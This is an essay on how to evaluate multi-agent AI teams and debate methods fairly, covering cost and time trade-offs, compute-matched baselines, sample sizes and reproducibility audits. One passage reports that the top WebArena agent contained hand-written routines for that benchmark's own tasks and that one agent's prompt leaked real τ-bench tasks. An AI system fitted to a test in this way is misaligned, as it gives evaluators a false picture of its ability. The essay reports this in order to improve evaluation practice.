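A team can be useful even if its work is no better than a single agent's. Suppose a job has four independent parts that take five minutes each. A single agent needs 20 minutes. A team that spends two minutes planning and four minutes putting the parts together needs 2 + 5 + 4 = 11 minutes, although its agents work for 26 minutes in total. In general, if planning takes p, the parts take t₁ to tₙ and integration takes m,

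team time = p + max(tᵢ) + m, and team work = p + Σtᵢ + m.

The team finishes sooner but does more work. If each part depends on the one before, the agents have to take turns and the team needs all 26 minutes.

Both patterns appeared in the web-application test.

| Model and effort | Median time, single agent | Median time, team |
|---|---|---|
| Sol, medium | 12.4 minutes | 11.9 minutes |
| Sol, max | 38.4 minutes | 27.6 minutes |
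| Opus, medium | 20.3 minutes | 26.6 minutes |
| Opus, max | 74.7 minutes | 174.1 minutes |

According to Vals AI, Sol's lead agent divided the application among parallel subagents within the first few minutes and tested the result itself. Opus's lead agent usually first wrote down how the parts should fit together, then started builders and testers in successive groups. Opus's team was slower than a single agent at both effort levels.

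The best argument for Sol's medium-effort team is that it saves time at equal cost. The team took about 12 minutes, while a single agent costing the same $3.07 would take roughly 26 to 30 minutes, based on interpolating its times in the same two ways as its scores. If these rough estimates are right, the team reached about the same quality in less than half the time.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes larger time savings in research. In the system, built in 2025, a lead agent plans a search and starts several subagents to look into different parts of it. Anthropic reports that it cut the time for complex questions by up to 90% by having the lead start three to five subagents at once and each subagent use at least three tools at once. A single agent can also run several searches at once, so part of the saving doesn't require a team. The lead also can't continue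 until the slowest subagent in each group has finished.

### Tasks too large for one context

The same research system was built for questions that need more reading than one context can hold. The lead agent saves its plan to an external memory because its context is cut off beyond 200,000 tokens. Each subagent searches in its own context and returns only a summary of its findings. In Anthropic's example, the task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found the answer by dividing up the companies, while a single agent searched them one after another and failed.

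On Anthropic's internal research test, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. This is a relative gain, so it could mean a rise from 30% to 57% or from 50% to 95%. The comparison also doesn't appear to be compute-matched. Single agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a typical team used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent.

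Anthropic itself concludes that agent teams succeed mostly by spending as many tokens as a hard question needs. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought the total to 95%.

This is almost the confound that compute-matched baselines are meant to remove, though it can still be a good reason to build a team. A single agent with a full context can't use more tokens productively, whereas subagents can. But a correlation with token use doesn't show that separate agents are the best way to use more tokens. The natural control would be a single agent that researches one company at a time, saves the names and clears its context. It would probably be slower than the team, but it might find the same board members.

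Switching to a better model can help more than using extra tokens. Anthropic found that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 gave a larger performance gain than doubling the token budget on Sonnet 3.7. In the web-application test, a single Opus agent at medium effort beat both of Sol's max-effort set-ups and cost less.

### When the evidence is split between agents

Splitting a task among agents also means that each agent knows only part of the relevant information. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) measures how much this can harm a group's decisions. Groups of four agents discussed two options, such as job candidates or properties, and then voted. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also had facts of its own, which together showed that the other option was better.

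Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. A single agent with all the facts in one context was right nearly every time. Each model had 400 attempts, so luck can't explain these gaps.

The experiment uses a deliberately misleading split, so it doesn't show how often real teams lose important facts. But a lead agent that receives only short summaries can face the same problem, especially if a subagent fails to identify a detail as important. Dividing evidence that would fit into one context creates a problem that a single agent doesn't have. When the evidence doesn't fit, both a team and a single agent that relies on notes will lose some information.

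Agents have similar trouble when they share code. Diyi Yang, senior author of a study described in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, says the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share a job. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game over 12 hours. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes, but few made it into the game because they often conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 got most of its changes accepted while its agents also worked on the same files as each other. All the games were bad, so coordinating the code was not enough to make a good product.

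Searching for security flaws is easier to divide among agents, because one agent's mistake doesn't break another's work. Anthropic gave 45 agents a forum and let them look for flaws in 15 software projects. With Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while separate agents without a forum found 21 using 6.5 million. The team found about three times as many flaws per token, but the separate agents were confined to the core code, and about half of the team's flaws were outside it. Counting only flaws in the core code, Anthropic judged the two methods about equally efficient.

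The comparison doesn't show what the forum added, because the team could also choose where to search. A better control would give separate agents the same freedom and the same number of tokens. They might use many of those tokens searching the same places, since copies of one model tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of the code the same name. If agents searching for flaws make choices that are this similar, a forum could help just by showing each agent where the others have already looked.

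## What must a study run and report for its claim to be credible?

Agents in a debate produce more responses and read more text than a model giving a single answer. They also revise their answers and may run on different models. Any of these differences can raise the score, so a study needs a control for each one before attributing a gain to the exchange between agents.

| Control | What it shares with the debate | If debate still wins, the gain didn't come from |
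|---|---|---|
| One call with a good prompt | Instructions and worked examples | Better wording |
| Vote over independent samples, equal calls | Number of responses | Having more answers |
| Vote over independent samples, equal money | The bill | Spending more, mostly on reading |
| One long chain of thought | The bill | More thinking |
| Isolated revision | Revision prompt and number of attempts | Trying again |
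| Revision after reading irrelevant text | Revision prompt and amount of reading | Longer prompts or examples of the right format |
| Vote across the same models, no exchange | The mix of models | Pooling what different models know |

Researchers can run these controls roughly in order and stop early. If debate loses to a vote at equal compute, it isn't worth using, and the later controls can only help explain why. If it beats the vote but ties with isolated revision, the gain came from revising, and a user could drop the exchange between agents. Nobody would use the irrelevant-text control in practice, but a study needs it to claim that the content of the arguments matters. The last control applies only to mixed teams.

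Whether a control isolates one cause depends on small details. In its isolated-revision control, *The Cost of Consensus* kept the debate's revision prompt and the agent's own earlier answer, and removed only the other agents' responses. It also shuffled the options in multiple-choice questions. Models tend to favour certain letters, so agents might otherwise agree because they share that bias.

Programming problems that come with tests need a different baseline, because a single model can keep trying until its program passes. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2024) compares three simple methods of this kind with three published agent systems that debug, search or reflect. "Retry" calls a model up to five times at temperature 0. "Warming" does the same but raises the temperature to 0.5 along the way, and "escalation" starts with a cheap model and moves to more expensive ones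 after each failure.

On HumanEval, the warming baseline was about as accurate as the best agent system. Two of the published systems cost over 50% more than warming, and the third cost over 50 times as much. HumanEval is fairly easy, and Kapoor and colleagues accept that the complex systems may help on harder programming tasks.

An agent that does nothing is also worth testing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent returning empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service test, while a GPT-4o agent passed 35%. Some of the tasks are deliberately impossible, and the scoring program counted them as solved if nothing changed.

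When a study tests a multi-agent team on long tasks, the single-agent baseline should have the same tools and plan as the team, and it should be able to save notes and clear its context.

### Tuning, separate data and repeated runs

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends that researchers describe how they tuned their method and apply the same procedure to the baselines. For example, if they try 12 settings for a debate, they should also try 12 for the voting baseline, then compare the best of each on questions not used for tuning.

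A study should test its system on questions that weren't used to develop it, because people can fit a system to a test without meaning to. Kapoor and colleagues examined 17 agent benchmarks in 2024 and found that only five had, or planned to have, suitable held-out data. The top agent on WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark among the 17, contained hand-written routines for the benchmark's own tasks. For example, it opened a user's profile by adding a fixed ending to the site's address, which would fail if the site changed its addresses. Researchers can cause the same problem if they design agent roles while reading the agent team's failures on the test questions.

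Leaks can also be accidental. After paying for their τ-bench runs, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*) used a language model to search the logs and found that one agent's prompt included real tasks from the benchmark. They then dropped that agent's results.

Repeated runs guard against reporting a lucky one. When Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reran published agents five times, many published scores were higher than the scores from all five reruns. A run picked at random would score higher than five others only one time in six. Some published baseline scores were lower than those from all five reruns. Both errors make the new method look better.

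Repeated runs on the same questions measure only the variation caused by the model's randomness. Fu and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.32 points over three runs of their single agent, but the choice of their 3,302 questions would add a standard error of about 0.7 points. A study should therefore report which kind of variation its error bars cover.

### How many questions does a study need?

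For the paired comparison introduced earlier, let d be the share of questions on which exactly one method is right, and g the true gain. If a study tests at the usual 5% level and wants an 80% chance of detecting the gain, it needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − g²)/g²

questions. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, which statisticians call the study's power. For a 2-point gain between methods that disagree in correctness on 10% of questions,

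n = 7.85 × (0.10 − 0.0004)/0.0004 ≈ 1,950.

| True gain | Questions needed, 10% disagreement | Questions needed, 20% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,840 | 15,690 |
| 2 points | 1,950 | 3,920 |
| 3 points | 860 | 1,740 |
| 5 points | 310 | 620 |

Detecting a gain half as large takes roughly four times as many questions. Even the full GSM8K test, with 1,319 questions, is too small to reliably detect a 2-point gain when the two systems disagree on 10% of questions.

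Many of the debate studies used 100 questions per task. If the true gain were 2 points, a study of that size would have only about a 10% chance of finding a significant result. The observed gap would have to be at least 6 points to be significant, so any study that found a significant gain would overstate the true gain at least threefold. If journals and conferences favour significant results, small studies can fill the literature with large gains even when the true gain is small.

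Small studies can't show that debate is useless either. If debate and the baseline disagree on 10% of 100 questions and tie in accuracy, the margin of error is about 6 points in each direction. With 1,950 questions and the same disagreement rate, the margin is 1.4 points, which is narrow enough to rule out most gains that would justify using debate.

Researchers who have too few questions can sometimes compensate by running each one several times. Suppose three quarters of the variance in the example comes from randomness in the answers, and the rest from lasting differences between the methods. Averaging five runs per question cuts the random part to a fifth, so about 780 questions are enough. This requires twice as many answers in total, so it is only worthwhile when good questions are scarce.

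#### Many comparisons

A study that tests debate on 20 benchmarks has a 64% chance of at least one false positive at the 5% significance level, if the tests are independent and debate has no real effect. The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, giving 0.25%. Detecting the 2-point gain then takes about 3,700 questions per benchmark. Naming one main comparison before the experiment avoids most of this increase in sample size.

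A paper that tests debate on several benchmarks and highlights any where it wins should correct for multiple comparisons, because each extra test is another chance of a false positive. The correction is unnecessary if the paper claims that debate beats every control, because debate must then pass every test, and adding tests makes that harder.

### A filled-in example

The table describes an invented study that uses the debate from the earlier cost example, with three agents, two rounds, 200-token questions and 300-token answers.

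| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Main comparison, chosen in advance | Debate against a vote at equal cost |
| Model | "Model X", version of 1 October 2026, called through its developer's own interface at temperature 0.7 |
| Questions | 2,000 multiple-choice questions, with options shuffled, and 300 others for tuning |
| Debate design | Each agent reads all three latest answers in full, and a majority vote picks the result |
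| Prompts and tuning | Full text of every prompt, with 12 settings tried for each method |
| Calls per question | Debate 9, vote 12 |
| Tokens read per question | Debate 7,200, vote 2,400 |
| Tokens written per question | Debate 2,700, vote 3,600 |
| Price and date | $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written on 12 October 2026, without caching |
| Cost per question | Debate 2.07 cents, vote 2.04 cents |
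| Median time | Debate 19 seconds, vote 7 seconds with all samples in parallel |
| Accuracy-cost curve, vote | 70.0% with 1 sample (0.17 cents), 78.5% with 9 (1.53), 79.0% with 12 (2.04), 79.2% with 24 (4.08) |
| Accuracy-cost curve, debate | 80.3% after one round (1.29 cents), 81.0% after two (2.07) |
| Main result | Debate alone right on 120 questions and the vote alone on 80, a gain of 2.0 points (95% interval 0.6 to 3.4) |
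| Isolated revision, 9 calls | 79.4%, so debate leads by 1.6 points (0.2 to 3.0) |
| Other controls | One long chain at equal cost 78.2%, irrelevant text 79.2% |
| Repeats | Gains of 1.7 and 2.2 points in two further runs |
| Cut-off or unreadable answers | Debate 0.3%, vote 0.2% |
| Per-question outputs | Every response and extracted answer, published with the code |
| Claim | On questions like these, copies of Model X do better by reading each other's answers than by voting at the same cost or revising alone |

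The claim is narrow because the study used one model and one kind of question. It would not support a title such as "Multi-agent systems reason better", and it does not cover teams with different roles or tasks that take an hour.

The exact model version matters because the same name can refer to different models. While building their leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model's weights without notice. Resellers could also serve versions at different numerical precisions under one name. A debate run in March and a vote run in June might therefore use different models, even if the paper names only one.

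Prices also change, so Kapoor and colleagues recommend in their 2024 paper that studies publish input and output token counts alongside dollar costs, which lets readers recalculate the costs at current prices. OpenAI, for example, cut the price of its o3 model by 80% after its release. The choice between tokens and dollars also affected the leaderboard's rankings. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the Pareto front for accuracy and tokens on three of eight benchmarks, but on only one when cost replaced tokens.

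Running time is harder to report accurately. The leaderboard's evaluations ran on hundreds of machines at once, and Kapoor and colleagues warn that providers' rate limits may have distorted the timings. A study that claims a multi-agent team is faster should measure time in a separate run under normal conditions.

Reporting the number of unreadable answers would have exposed several of the faults described earlier, including debates that ran out of context. Per-question outputs are even more useful because they let a reader calculate the paired interval, check how the program extracted the answers, and plot the vote's curve for any smaller number of samples. The description of the debate should cover the dozen or so design decisions that Motger and colleagues found papers often leave out.

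### Existing standards

Most of these recommendations are not new. Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that agent evaluations must control for cost even if nobody cares about the money, because repeated attempts can raise accuracy without any new idea. *AstaBench* (2025) similarly lists computational cost and tool use as confounders that a report on research agents must account for.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard put part of this into practice. Its software records tokens and costs automatically, and its developers ran nine models on nine benchmarks, making 21,730 attempts costing about $40,000 in total. They published all the logs and plotted accuracy against both cost and tokens. Researchers comparing a multi-agent team with repeated sampling could use the software to track tokens and costs, but they would still have to add the compute-matched vote themselves.

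Zhu and colleagues' Agentic Benchmark Checklist is mainly for people who build benchmarks. It covers whether a task tests the intended ability, whether the scoring detects success, and how developers report results. The 13 reporting items include statistical significance, guidance on interpretation and suitable baselines. Reporting these items would improve a debate study, but the study must also compare methods at equal compute.

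The machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026) requires a checklist with every paper and rejects papers without one before review. Its current guidance on statistics appears in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026). Authors may answer "Yes" if they give error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests for at least the experiments behind their main claims. They should also explain how they calculated the error bars and which source of variation these capture. ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist*, used for language-processing papers, draws largely on the 2021 NeurIPS version.

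An author could follow all this guidance on error bars and still compare a multi-agent system that generates nine responses with a baseline that generates one. It would help to also ask whether the strongest simple baseline got the same inference compute, and in what unit that compute was measured.

### How far papers follow the standards

Authors fill in these checklists themselves, and reviewers rarely have time to check the answers against the code. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) points out that someone who fabricated their results could complete a checklist as easily as anyone else.

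Recent audits show that papers often publish code without publishing enough to check their results. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues (*Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*) used an AI agent to inspect 100 randomly chosen experimental papers. Code was available for 87, but only eight papers had code that the agent could match to every result it traced. The agent also reported 609 discrepancies between papers and code, 388 of them of high or medium severity. Eleven researchers checked 120 of its findings and judged only 1.7% to be wrong, so the agent seems fairly reliable about the problems it reports.

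Attempts to reproduce papers often fail to confirm all their claims. SAI, co-founded by a University of Chicago computer scientist, tried to reproduce the 168 papers chosen for talks at the ICML 2026 conference. It completed 105 reproductions, only eight of which confirmed more than 80% of a paper's claims, according to the Chinese outlet 虎嗅网's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) ("OpenAI researcher: none of us read papers any more"). In a larger effort, volunteers used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers from the same conference. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that they fully reproduced 266 papers, while 23% had at least one claim that was contested or judged false.

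Many reproductions fail because of missing files, broken software or unavailable models, so these figures don't mean that most of the results are wrong. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, checked 133 tables and figures from 36 papers, and 85 of the first checks were unsuccessful. For 68 of those, they saw no reason to ask the papers' authors for changes, since a run may be too expensive or the data private. They eventually raised 20 issues, and the authors' responses and further checks resolved all of them.

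Reproducers make mistakes as well. In the volunteer effort, different teams got conflicting results for 242 papers. In one case, the organisers withdrew a claim that a paper was wrong, because the reproduction had compared running times in different units (Dong et al.).

Zhu and colleagues found weak reporting among benchmarks too. None of the ten popular agent benchmarks they assessed met all of the study's reporting criteria, and eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in their own design or implementation.

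A result can also be reproducible without resting on a fair comparison. Huang and colleagues reproduced debate's gain over a single answer on GSM8K, but the gain disappeared when they compared debate with a compute-matched vote. Auditors who only reran the original code would have marked the claim as confirmed.

### What strict standards cost

The full set of controls is cheap for short questions. One run of the invented study, with 24 samples per question and all the single-model controls, would cost about $240, or about $1,900 at GPT-6.2 Astra's standard prices, which are eight times as high. A model that reasons for thousands of tokens would cost more, but nearly every group that can afford to develop a debate method could also afford a matched vote.

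Controls can be expensive to run on long agent tasks. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues estimated that one run of a programming agent on all of SWE-bench could cost over $8,000. At that price, running a team and five controls three times each could cost more than $144,000. Even the leaderboard's developers skipped one combination of model and benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000. According to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), evaluating one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks costs a median of roughly $800, but that covers only one run.

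Testing on part of a benchmark saves money, but *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) warns that it can cover the wrong groups of tasks. A random sample from every group is safer than the first 50 tasks, and the result still needs an uncertainty interval.

In *standard error of what now*, Recht (2025) raises a more basic objection to adding rules, criticising the growing number of statistical questions in the NeurIPS checklist. The 2021 checklist had one, about error bars, which Recht considers reasonable for methods that involve randomness. Recht calls the later additions "statistics creep" and suggests that they could strangle a successful research culture.

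This objection is persuasive for large effects. Readers don't need a significance test to see that the hand-designed financial team's 96.5% is better than the vote's 57.0%. The important question there was whether the single agent had the same plan and tools, which error bars don't show. But most disputed debate gains are between one and three points, where a few lucky answers can change which method scores higher.

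Exploratory papers can avoid much of the expense by making smaller claims. A group with $100 could describe a new way for agents to exchange answers, show 50 examples and explain why it might work. The group should still run a matched vote on those 50 examples, but it needs every control only if it claims to know why accuracy rose. NeurIPS (2026) has a category for highly original ideas that are too broad to validate in one paper, although the claims in these papers still need strong support.

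The same conference's category for negative results is less suited to routine checks. Under its guidelines, a submission should offer a surprising result and a deeper explanation, and another tie between debate and voting would surprise few people. Such a study might fit better in the reproducibility track described in NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026), which is open to careful replications, whether or not they confirm the original claim, once the journal TMLR has reviewed them.

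Sharing data would lower the cost of these baselines. If one group publishes 40 independent answers to each question from an open model, later groups can calculate the result of voting over up to 40 samples without generating them again. They would only need to use the same model, prompts and settings for their own method, or rerun a small part of the sampling to check that nothing has changed.
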